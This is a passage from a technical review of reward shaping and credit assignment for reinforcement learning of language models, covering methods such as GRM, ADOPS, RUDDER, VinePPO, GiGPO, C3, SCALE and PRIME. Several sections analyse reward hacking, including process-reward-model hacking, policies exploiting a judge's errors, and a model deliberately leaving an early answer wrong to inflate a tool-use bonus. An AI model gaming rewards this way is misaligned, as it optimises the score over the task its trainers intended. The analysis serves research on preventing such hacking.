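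| Method | Runs | Compared with plain RND | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | Never scored | – |
| GRM, normalised | 10 | Lower | 0.009 |
| GRM, not normalised | 10 | Lower | 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | Lower | 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher | not given |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher | 0.038 |
| ADOPES, half-size bonus | 20 | Higher | not given |

PBIM had only one run per version, but the cause of its failure is clear. In an episode of N moves, PBIM subtracts the first move's bonus on the last move, multiplied by 1/γᴺ⁻¹. Episodes could last 4,500 moves and the bonus had a discount of 0.99, so this multiplier could reach about 4 × 10¹⁹. A bonus of 0.001 on the first move would then lead to a deduction of about 4 × 10¹⁶ on the last. Forbes and colleagues found final rewards of this order of magnitude in their logs. The resulting updates almost immediately drove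 the probability of standing still to 1. In DoorKey, with at most 640 moves and a discount of 0.995, the multiplier never exceeds about 25.

Shorter delays keep the repayment from exploding, and GRM did best with D = 1 in single trial runs. But an agent that repays each bonus on its next move can quickly learn that the bonus is worthless, and the bonus then stops guiding it.

The PIES agents did well early on, but their scores dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. This modified版 of PIES faded the bonus in the reward instead of a bias on the choice of action, so for the first half of training it amounted to RND with a shrinking bonus. Its early success suggests that the standard RND bonus was too large. ADOPES with a half-size bonus also learned faster than the other versions.

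The evidence that ADOPES beats the plain bonus is modest. The p-value of 0.038 would not remain significant after correction for the three versions of ADOPS tested, and the comparison does not include plain RND with a smaller bonus. The evidence of an advantage over PIES is much stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions.

### Step scores for language models

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) applies GRM and ADOPS to the step scores of process reward models. It uses the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from a test covering many subjects. Each line of a solution is labelled +1 if good and −1 if poor.

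Adding these labels to a reward of 1 for a correct answer favours long solutions. A wrong solution with twelve good lines scores 12, while a right one with five good lines scores 6. With no discounting, Forbes and colleagues use a simple form of GRM that subtracts the solution's average label from each line:

F′(t) = F(t) − average of F over the solution

The labels then add up to zero for every solution. This version of ADOPS needs no value network. It caps the total for a wrong solution just below that of the best correct one, and raises the totals of the other correct solutions to match the best.

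For each question, they checked which solutions had the highest total score. They also tested Delta, an earlier correction for step rewards. The figures are percentages of all solutions:

| Reward | Correct, highest total | Correct, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
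| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

The 44.8 per cent is high mostly because the definition includes every correct solution that scored below the top one, even if the top one was also correct. The 3.2 per cent is more worrying, because it means that about three in ten of the top-scoring solutions were wrong.

The zeros for GRM follow from the algebra. When the labels add up to zero, a solution's total equals its reward for correctness, so no wrong solution can outscore a correct one. The analysis ranks recorded solutions without training a model, so it gives no evidence that a model would learn faster or better with the converted labels.

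### When the guarantee removes the signal

In standard GRPO training there would be no difference at all. GRPO gives each attempt one score, and with these labels the score is

Rᵢ + [sum of F′ over attempt i] = Rᵢ + 0

Every advantage is therefore the same as with the outcome reward alone, so the judge uses extra compute without changing what the model learns. A group in which every attempt fails still provides no learning signal, although a denser signal would be most useful there.

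An algorithm that scores each line by the rewards that follow it would still receive a signal, but subtracting the average label can favour wrong answers. Suppose two solutions share their first two lines, both labelled good (+1). One continues with two lines labelled poor (−1) and reaches the right answer. Its average label is 0, so its labels stay at +1, +1, −1 and −1. The other continues with two lines labelled good and gets the answer wrong. Its average is 1, so all four of its labels become 0. After the shared lines, the labels therefore add up to −2 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

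Over the whole solution, the right solution earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, as intended. But from the third line onwards, the right solution earns −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, while the wrong one earns 0, so an update based on these later rewards pushes the model towards the wrong continuation. This happens because the average includes lines that the model has not yet written, which the 2024 version of GRM does not allow. Subtracting the total of all the labels at the end instead would give both continuations −2 from the labels, and the right one would still earn 1 more than the wrong one.

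ADOPS can leave reward differences between wrong solutions, up to its limit, so GRPO may still be able to learn from a group in which every attempt fails. The update from that group depends entirely on the judge's scores.

### Claims of invariance for language models

The same tension affects recent papers that appeal to the potential-based shaping theorem. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. To test whether a tool call helped, they prompt the model for an answer just before the call and again after it has reasoned about the result. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and the bonus Δ is the later score minus the earlier one.

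With the answer's score as the potential Φ and no discounting, Δ has the form Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and the paper cites the theorem on this basis. But the theorem needs the whole sum, from the question to a final potential of zero:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [0 − Φ(s₂)] = −Φ(s₀)

TACO includes only the middle bracket, so the total depends on what the model does. Δ is +2 if the model is wrong before the tool call and right after it, but 0 if it is right both times. Both attempts end with the correct answer, yet the bonus is larger for the one with the worse early reasoning. Feng and colleagues show that writing the answer early doesn't increase Δ, because it changes both scores equally, but this doesn't cover a model that leaves its early answer wrong on purpose.

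TACO also scales Δ within each GRPO group, and ignores it when the call turned a right answer into a wrong one. Feng and colleagues partly acknowledge these departures, and present the theorem as support for the form of the bonus, not as a guarantee for the full method. Restoring the missing brackets would make GRPO cancel the whole bonus, so TACO's bonus has an effect only because it breaks the condition.

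The 7-billion-parameter model still performed well, averaging 68.1 per cent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7 per cent for the best similar agent. On five of those benchmarks, replacing the difference between the two scores with their sum reduced the average from 72.0 to 67.5 per cent. These results support using the bonus in training, but they don't test whether it changes the optimal policy.

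*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts, at each token, how much text is still to come. The target is −(1 − γᵏ) when k tokens remain, so it rises towards 0 as the end approaches. With γ = 0.999, it is about −0.63 with 1,000 tokens left and −0.10 with 100 left. The paper proposes using the prediction as a potential, and correctly states that the shaping reward must use the same discount as the return and that the potential must be zero at the end.

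Zhang and colleagues also require the predictor to stay fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko's result allows the potential to change if each state keeps the value it had when the agent arrived there. Zhang and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning with this reward, so its effect is unknown. Under GRPO with one score per attempt, it would cancel out. With a learned value function, it would act as a first guess at the value, perhaps a poor one, because being near the end of an answer doesn't mean being near a correct one.

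A score for a whole solution fits the theorem less closely. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a "thinking reward model" on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces to judge which trace in each pair was better organised and more efficient. They used only traces that led to correct answers, so that the score would measure reasoning quality separately from correctness. Adding the score to reinforcement learning improved performance by up to 3.9 per cent.

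A score for reasoning cannot be potential-based in the theorem's sense, because it is meant to give different totals to different solutions to the same problem. Giving it only to correct answers would keep every correct answer above every wrong one, but a less accurate model could still get a higher average reward, as can happen with DeepSeek's language-consistency reward. For example, a correct answer might get 1 plus a bonus for its reasoning. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a bonus of 0.5 would then average 1.20, while one that is right 85 per cent of the time with a bonus of 0.3 would average about 1.11.

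## Estimating each action's contribution to the outcome

A designer can also make the learning signal denser without adding anything to the reward. On this view, the designer should leave an eval-correct outcome reward as it is and improve only how it is divided among the actions. Ideally, each action gets its true advantage, which has to be estimated during training. Better estimates make the updates less noisy, but they cannot replace exploration.

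### Step credits for one failed attempt

Suppose a language model writes a solution in four steps and would solve the problem 40 per cent of the time from the question alone. Its chance of success is still 0.4 after the first step, rises to 0.8 after the second and falls to 0.2 after the third. The fourth step gives a wrong answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discounting, the chance of success is the value V. Each step's advantage, which measures how much the step helped or hurt, is the change in V: 0, +0.4, −0.6 and −0.2.

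Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.4 from this attempt's reward of 0 and gives every step −0.4, including the good one. This error averages out across attempts. Of the attempts that share the first two steps, 80 per cent succeed and score +0.6, while the rest score −0.4. Their average is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.4, which is the second step's true advantage. At other steps the average can differ from the advantage, but only by a baseline, which does not affect the expected update.

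The estimate is noisy. The scores after the second step have a standard deviation of 0.4, so reducing the standard error of their mean to 0.1 takes 16 attempts that share the same first two steps, and a model rarely writes the same two steps that many times.

### Learned values

The classical remedy is to train a *critic*, a table or network that estimates the value of each state. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* corrects the estimate after every move:

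V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If V is exact, δ equals the action's advantage on average. In the four-step example, the values of δ are the step credits.

TD learning can update its estimates before an episode ends, but it corrects each estimate using another that may be wrong. In the ten-step corridor, with all values starting at zero, the first walk to the goal changes only the value of the square next to the goal. With α = 0.1, the value at the start is about 10⁻¹⁰ after ten walks straight to the goal, and it takes nearly a hundred such walks to reach half its correct level. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay before the reward.

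*Monte Carlo* estimates use the return that actually followed. They contain no errors from other estimates, but they include the luck of everything that happened later. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which PPO normally uses, blends the two:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the next estimate counts. With λ = 1, the sum telescopes to Gₜ − V(sₜ), which is the actual return minus a baseline. For the failed attempt, an exact critic gives these credits:

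| Step | Chance before | Chance after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.025 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | +0.05 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

A low λ looks best here because the critic is exact. Suppose instead that it values the state after the second step at 0.3, when the true value is 0.8. With λ = 0, the second step's credit falls from +0.4 to −0.1. Every attempt that takes this good step receives the same wrong penalty, and more data will not remove it unless the critic improves. With λ = 1, the second step's credit does not use that estimate, and the third step's credit uses it only as a baseline. A critic's errors therefore change the expected update when λ is below 1, but affect only its noise when λ is 1.

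A λ below 1 also gives more credit to recent actions. With γλ = 0.95, a change in value 100 steps after an action gets only 0.6 per cent of the weight of an immediate change. This does no harm if the critic's value estimate reflects an action's effect at once, but if the estimate changes only much later, the action gets almost no credit.

### Redistributing the return

RUDDER moves the reward to the steps that led to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, on finished episodes to predict the return of the whole episode at every step. Each action's reward is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end adds the difference between the actual return and the last prediction.

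With exact predictions, the failed attempt's four steps receive 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.2. The first step's 0.4 is the model's chance of success before starting, so every attempt at this problem gets it. The rewards add up to 0, which is the original return. If the network instead predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the steps receive 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.2. These add up to 0.1, so a correction of −0.1 brings the total back to 0.

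Each episode's total reward stays the same, so each policy's expected return does too, and the ranking of policies cannot change. This requires γ = 1, because with γ < 1, moving a reward to an earlier step would increase its discounted value.

Algebraically, the method is potential-based shaping in which the potential is the predicted return and the final potential is zero. The prediction depends on the latest action, but the amount subtracted at each step is fixed before the agent chooses its action, so the agent can compare actions without adding anything back.

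The redistribution is also meant to make learning simpler. If the predictions are exact, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging its immediate reward. If the predictions are inexact, the agent must still count later rewards, because the guarantee applies to the total reward and ignoring part of it may lead the agent to learn the wrong policy.

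The network can also credit the wrong step. If a later screen shows that the agent holds a key, the network can predict success from that screen and ignore the action that picked it up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the network the differences between successive states.

In one test by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, where only the first two of 20 moves affected the outcome, RUDDER learned the task far faster than potential-based shaping with any of three potentials. The results on 52 Atari games were less clear, with PPO reaching a higher final score with RUDDER in 29 games and without it in 23. RUDDER's scores were considerably higher on four games chosen for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, but each result is an average of only three training runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that training the LSTM takes extra time, that it struggles with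 very long episodes, and that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

Some later methods don't use the sequence of predictions. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits a reward for each state and action so that the rewards sum as closely as possible to the episode's return. Unless such a method corrects the remaining error, the sum only approximates the return, so the guarantee is also only approximate.

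### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the usual question. Instead of asking what an action will lead to, they ask how likely the action was, given what happened. Their *hindsight distribution* h(a|s, z) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the return was z. The credit for the action is

(1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s, z)) · z

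Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time after action a and 20 per cent after action b. Four in five successes therefore follow a, so h is 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, while π is 0.5 for both. A success after a receives a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = +0.375, and a success after b receives 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5. Failures receive no credit because their return is zero. Multiplying each credit by its action's success rate gives averages of +0.3 for a and −0.3 for b, which are the true advantages.

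If the choice of action makes no difference to the outcome, h equals π and the credit is exactly zero in every episode. An ordinary return would give such an action large credits that cancel only on average. But the method has to estimate h, and the proof that it is unbiased assumes the estimate is right. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that estimating h usually takes an extra model, or an extra pass through the policy with the outcome included in the input.

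Another version by Harutyunyan and colleagues conditions on the states the agent later reaches, and can update actions the agent did not take. But a later state can reveal which action the agent took even when that action made no difference to the reward. Suppose a red door and a blue door lead to the same prize, the agent picks each half the time, and each door leaves a stamp of its colour. When the agent collects the prize, the stamp shows which door it used, so h is 1 for that door and 0 for the other. The method multiplies the reward by h/π − 1, which is +1 for the used door and −1 for the other. These credits average to zero over many episodes, so they only add noise. A language model would always have this problem, because its state contains every token it has written.

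COCOA, which Meulemans and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this by conditioning on the rewarding event rather than on the state in which it occurred, as *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives its formula as

P(u′|s, a) / P(u′|s) − 1

where u′ is usually the later reward. The prize is equally likely through either door, so both doors now get zero credit in every episode.

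The same paper criticizes COCOA because an action can cause a reward and still receive no credit. Giving no credit may be right for training, because if two actions lead to the reward equally often, the agent has no reason to prefer either, even though each caused the reward when the agent took it. The disagreement reflects Pignatelli and colleagues' finding that researchers share an informal idea of credit but seldom discuss its exact mathematical definition.

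Hindsight can also improve the baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives conditions under which a baseline that uses later events stays unbiased and reduces variance. For example, an agent that plans a delivery route can subtract the effect of that day's weather, because its choice of route did not affect the weather. It should not subtract the effect of a traffic jam on the route it chose, because that choice led to the delay.

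### Fresh continuations from each prefix

A trainer can return a language model to any point in an answer by feeding it the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace PPO's critic. At the end of each reasoning step, the model writes K fresh continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates V at that point. The step's advantage is the change in this share over that step. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the policy learns from the original attempt.

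The update is correct in expectation for any K, even K = 1, and a larger K makes it less noisy. With the default of K = 9, the second step in the example gets +0.4 on average, with a standard error of √((0.24 + 0.16)/9) ≈ 0.21. That is about half the noise of GRPO's score for the same step.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on both sets. They kept the settings tuned for PPO and changed only the advantage estimates, so the comparison with PPO isolates their effect well. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer updates that it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds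 with the large one.

They also tested why PPO's critic did worse. They estimated the true value of many partial solutions, using 256 continuations for each. Then they sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so only slightly more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance.

This happened even though the critic scored well on the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, but credit assignment depends on small differences in value between possible next steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of VinePPO's estimates shrank.

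The method takes a lot of computation when answers are long. If an answer has 20 equal steps, sampling nine continuations from the start of every step generates about 95 times as much text as the answer itself. Like GRPO's groups, continuations also provide little training signal on problems the model almost never solves.

### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

GiGPO, the method in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), gets step-level credit from attempts that the trainer has already collected. Agents that work on the same task often return to the same situation, such as a page of search results in an online shop. GiGPO calls this an *anchor state*, gathers every action that the agents took there, and compares the discounted returns that followed. *State2State* (2026) gives the combined advantage as

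A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ

where Aᴱ compares whole attempts, as GRPO does, Aˢ compares actions at the anchor state, and ω sets the weight of the second comparison.

The random agent in the earlier corridor example reached the goal on its fortieth move, after 15 moves in the wrong direction. If it stepped left from a square on move 5 and right from the same square on move 21, GRPO would give both moves the same credit. GiGPO would compare their discounted returns, 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70 for the step left and 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83 for the step right, and favour the step right.

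This adds almost no computation because it needs no extra attempts, but it works only where states recur. If an agent reaches a page that appears nowhere else in the group, the method can only compare whole attempts. This is common when agents search freely and build up different histories. According to *TreeHCA* (2026), GiGPO then matches histories that are similar rather than identical, so the actions it compares may come from slightly different situations.

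### Language models that judge their own actions in hindsight

HCAPO (*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) applies the hindsight idea to language-model agents without training a separate model of h. The model that chooses the actions also serves as the critic. It scores how likely each recorded action is, given the earlier situation and the successful outcome. An action gets more credit if including the outcome makes it more likely.

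*TreeHCA* shows why this aim is sensible. When the reward is only success or failure, the ratio h/π ranks the actions in a state by their chance of success. In the two-action example, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for action a and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for action b.

HCAPO approximates this ratio by dividing each action's score by the average score in the attempt, rather than by the action's original probability, and then limiting the result. Suppose an agent almost always opens a page in some situation, so the probability is 0.9 both with and without hindsight. The exact ratio is 1, so the action gets no credit. If the average score in the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO multiplies the action's credit by 1.5 before any limit applies. Routine actions can therefore get credit for being predictable. The paper itself names two other weaknesses: small models may reason too poorly to judge their actions, and the added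 hindsight makes the input unlike what the model normally receives.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, RICL. A language model reads what happened after an action and writes feedback on that action. The agent's model then reads this feedback and assigns new probabilities to the possible actions. RICL treats the change in an action's log-probability as an estimate of its advantage.

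RICL needed about a hundredth as many samples as Monte Carlo estimation to reach similar accuracy in a one-dimensional world where the agent had to fetch a key at one end and open a door at the other. It needed fewer because it used the language model's prior knowledge of keys and doors, so the reduction may be smaller in unfamiliar tasks. The paper also proves that the change in log-probability is always the advantage under some reward function. This guarantee is weak because it holds for any change, including one caused by bad feedback, and it does not show that the reward function is the task's own.

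### Replacing one message in a team's work

When a task is divided among several language-model agents, the trainer has to work out what each agent's message contributed. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called C3, which returns to the point just before a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other messages. If four messages lead to average rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the best one gets a credit of 1 − 1/3 ≈ +0.67.

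To test the estimates, Chen and colleagues compared them with a reference based on 16 new continuations per message. In a two-agent team, where one agent plans and the other solves, estimates from four continuations per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference. Two such references correlate with each other at only 0.73, so there was little room to do better. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data still left it below the continuation-based estimates.

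They then trained two-agent teams five times with each of three methods, limiting each message to 512 tokens. On the MATH500 benchmark, C3 reached 82.8 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent when both agents shared one score per attempt and 69.3 per cent with a learned critic. On the easier GSM8K problems, all three were within a point of one another. When the limit was 2,048 tokens, C3 raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.3 points over the starting model, and the learned critic raised it by 1.2. This second comparison used only one trained model per method.

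C3 can take less computation than it appears to, because it reuses everything before the replaced message. Generating two plans with four solutions each takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs of a two-agent team take 16.

However, an estimate can be right on average and still not be useful. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. For the opening message, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.15 in a chain of five agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The correlation fell partly because the noise grew somewhat, but mainly because the first agent in the long chain had little influence on the result, so its possible messages differed very little in their effect.

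An alternative that takes less computation is to remove an agent and measure how well the team does without it, as in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). Chen and colleagues object that the remaining agents then read something they would never normally see, which biases the estimate however many runs the trainer makes. They also show that this bias is the same for every message the removed agent might have written at that point. The bias therefore doesn't change the expected update when the team's score without the agent serves only as a baseline for training that agent, though it does distort comparisons between agents.

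### When a credit estimate is valid

Zhang sets out the conditions for a valid comparison between an action and a replayed alternative. The trainer must restore the same state before each action, and both actions must be possible in that state. Both continuations must then follow the same rules, including the policy that finishes the attempt, the time limit, the reward and the sources of randomness. Under these conditions, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the effect of taking one action rather than the other.

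This effect depends on the conditions the trainer chose. The third step in the four-step example gets −0.6 because this model rarely recovers from it. A stronger model might recover easily, and the same step would then get a credit close to zero. Estimates therefore go out of date as the policy learns.

Feeding an agent its old conversation may not restore the earlier state, because it does not undo actions such as sending an email or changing a database. Chen and colleagues therefore require the log to contain everything that affects what follows, such as tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. A trainer can redraw a truly random element instead of logging it, which adds noise but no bias. If anything else is missing from the log, they offer no guarantee.

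Zhang also proves that, without a restored state or further assumptions, a text log may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. The proof uses a hidden coin toss that decides which of two actions occurs, and a reward that is always 1. To make this concrete, suppose a technician presses button 1 when a warning light is on and button 0 when it is off. The log records the button and the result, which is always a success, but not the light. Two different machines could produce this log:

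- On one machine, button 1 always works and button 0 works only when the light is off. Choosing button 1 over button 0 raises the success rate by 0.5 on average.
- On the other, button 0 always works and button 1 works only when the light is on. Choosing button 1 lowers the success rate by 0.5.

Both machines produce identical logs, so collecting more of this data would not help distinguish them. Logs are enough to estimate an action's contribution only if, among cases with the same recorded history, both actions occur and the choice between them is unrelated to any unrecorded factor that affects the result.

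Ordinary training usually meets the first of these conditions, because the model chooses its action from the text it has read, so a hidden light cannot influence the choice. The condition can fail when logs come from people or other systems that saw more than was logged, or when a method ignores part of what the model read. GiGPO may group two visits to the same shop page even though only one agent had already read the customer's full requirements. That agent may choose differently on the page and also shop better afterwards, which makes its choice look better than it was. This distorts the average update less than the ranking, because returns from other attempts still work as a baseline.

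Fresh continuations and C3 satisfy Zhang's conditions when the log is complete. Learned critics and hindsight scores from a language model do not run the alternative action, so Zhang treats them as predictions that researchers should check against real continuations. These predictions can still be useful, especially where replay is impossible.

### Critics for long agent tasks

Replay is often impossible or too resource-intensive in long agent tasks, so researchers are still trying to improve critics. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026), Liu, Kai and colleagues tested PPO's critic on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They sampled several actions from the same point, ran the task to the end several times after each one, and checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results. The critic was less accurate for decisions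 further from the end of the task, and its accuracy approached chance for the earliest ones.

Their method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability p that the agent will complete the task. The change in p after each action becomes an extra credit, spread over earlier steps in the same way as in GAE. SCALE adds this to the ordinary advantage:

Â = Âᵛ + βcÂˢ

Here Âᵛ comes from predicted returns, Âˢ comes from predicted success, and β is a fixed weight. The factor c runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the success predictions currently are. It is the product of two scores, one based on the average squared error and the other on explained variance. If the predictions are right on average, the two scores are equal, so predictions that explain half the variation in success give c = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

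These are success rates for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, averaged over three runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Best other method tested | 91.4% | 76.6% | 94.5% | 79.7% |
| SCALE | 93.4% | 78.1% | 97.4% | 83.8% |

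GiGPO's large lead over GRPO is good evidence that step-level credit helps in these tasks, where states often recur. SCALE leads the best alternative by 1.5 to 4.1 points.

Further tests on two tool-use benchmarks suggest that the new credit accounts for only part of SCALE's gain over PPO. On BFCL-v4, the full method scored 51.75 per cent and PPO 36.25. When Liu and colleagues kept the success prediction but did not use it for credit, the score was 46.25, so about two thirds of the gain remained. Learning to predict success probably also improves the critic's other predictions. Without the success prediction, the score was 43.25, still seven points above PPO, perhaps because SCALE gives one advantage to each whole action rather than to each token.

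The tests also show that relying on an imperfect critic can lower the score. When SCALE used only the immediate change in predicted success, as GAE does with λ = 0, the score dropped to 39.75, lower than with no success credit. Leaving out the reliability factor c gave 48.00.

The factor c limits the influence of a bad critic, but it does not catch every kind because it measures how well the predictions fit overall. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a critic can do well on such a measure while ranking next steps at close to chance. Where the environment allows it, comparing a sample of the critic's rankings with real continuations would be a more direct check.

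SCALE also departs slightly from leaving the reward alone when a task gives partial reward for partial success. Its extra credit counts only full completion, so the combined update favours completion more than the original reward does.

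## Rewarding intermediate steps with a learned judge

The credit estimates in the previous section measure how much a step changed the chance of a right answer. A *process reward* instead depends on whether the step itself is correct. It comes from a process reward model (PRM), a network that takes the problem and the solution so far as input and scores the latest step, usually between 0 and 1.

If a model makes an algebra mistake in the third of ten steps, a judge can give that step a low score without penalizing the first two. A judge can also catch solutions that reach the right answer by luck. If the model drops a minus sign twice, the errors may cancel, and an outcome reward then makes both errors more likely.

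A check of the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the designer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers, this check doesn't measure everything they want, and they have a reason to add step rewards that change which behaviour scores highest. Such a change distorts the objective if only the answer matters.

In an early comparison, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) reported that models trained with feedback on final answers alone got about as many final answers right as models trained with feedback on steps, but more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

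It is not always clear what a correct step is. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a wrong step can help by ruling out a dead end. This uncertainty was one reason DeepSeek left process rewards out of R1's training.

### How the judge learns

Researchers trained the first judges on human labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written mathematics solutions. The judge learns to predict a step's label from the problem and the steps so far. Researchers still use PRM800K, but few can afford to collect a similar dataset.

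*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the annotators with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. The judge is trained once on these labels and then scores new solutions without further sampling. VinePPO samples continuations in the same way, but does so for every new solution during training. Cui and colleagues estimate that labelling by continuation takes about ten times as many samples per step as collecting whole solutions.

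The labels can be lenient. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counted a step as correct if any of eight sampled continuations succeeded. In the four-step example from the previous section, the third step cut the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2. At least one of eight continuations would still succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83, so this rule would usually label the mistake as correct. Using the share of successes as the label avoids this, but a stronger model would still recover from more bad steps and produce higher labels.

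Other methods need no step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls them *implicit* because they infer step scores from weaker evidence, such as whether the final answer was right. In PRIME, the method that Cui and colleagues propose, the judge is a second copy of the language model. Its score for a whole solution y is

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_φ is the judge, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β is 0.05. Training treats this score as the log-odds that the solution is correct, so it raises the score of solutions that pass the answer check and lowers the others. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score splits into one reward per token:

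r(yₜ) = β log [π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)]

If the judge gives a token twice the probability that the frozen model does, the token's reward is 0.05 × 0.69 ≈ 0.035. For the judge to give a 500-token solution a 90 per cent probability of being correct, the rewards must add up to 2.2, so the judge must make each token about 9 per cent more likely on average than the frozen model does.

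Training fits only the total of the token scores, so the individual scores are a by-product, though they may still be good. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of judge, trained it on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. Adding step-level data did not further improve the judge's ability to choose among finished solutions.

### Updating the judge during training

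A judge trained once becomes less reliable as the policy learns. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain that the policy increasingly produces texts unlike those the judge was trained on, so the judge must extrapolate. Training the policy also selects for the judge's errors, since texts that the judge overrates earn more reward and become more common.

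PRIME keeps training the judge along with the policy. The policy generates four solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the results update both the judge and the policy. If the policy produces a wrong solution that the judge rates highly, that solution becomes a training example for the judge with the label 0. Updating the judge this way would be impractical with human step labels, because people would have to label new solutions throughout the run.

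Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. PRIME reached the same outcome reward as training on the outcome alone with 2.5 times fewer samples. The average score on seven benchmarks started at 28.8 and after 240 steps was 41.0 with PRIME and 36.9 without the judge. PRIME reached 36.8 after 80 steps, but its score then stayed flat until step 160. Updating the judge was essential to the result, and a judge that started as a copy of the policy's starting model worked better than one trained in advance on extra solutions.

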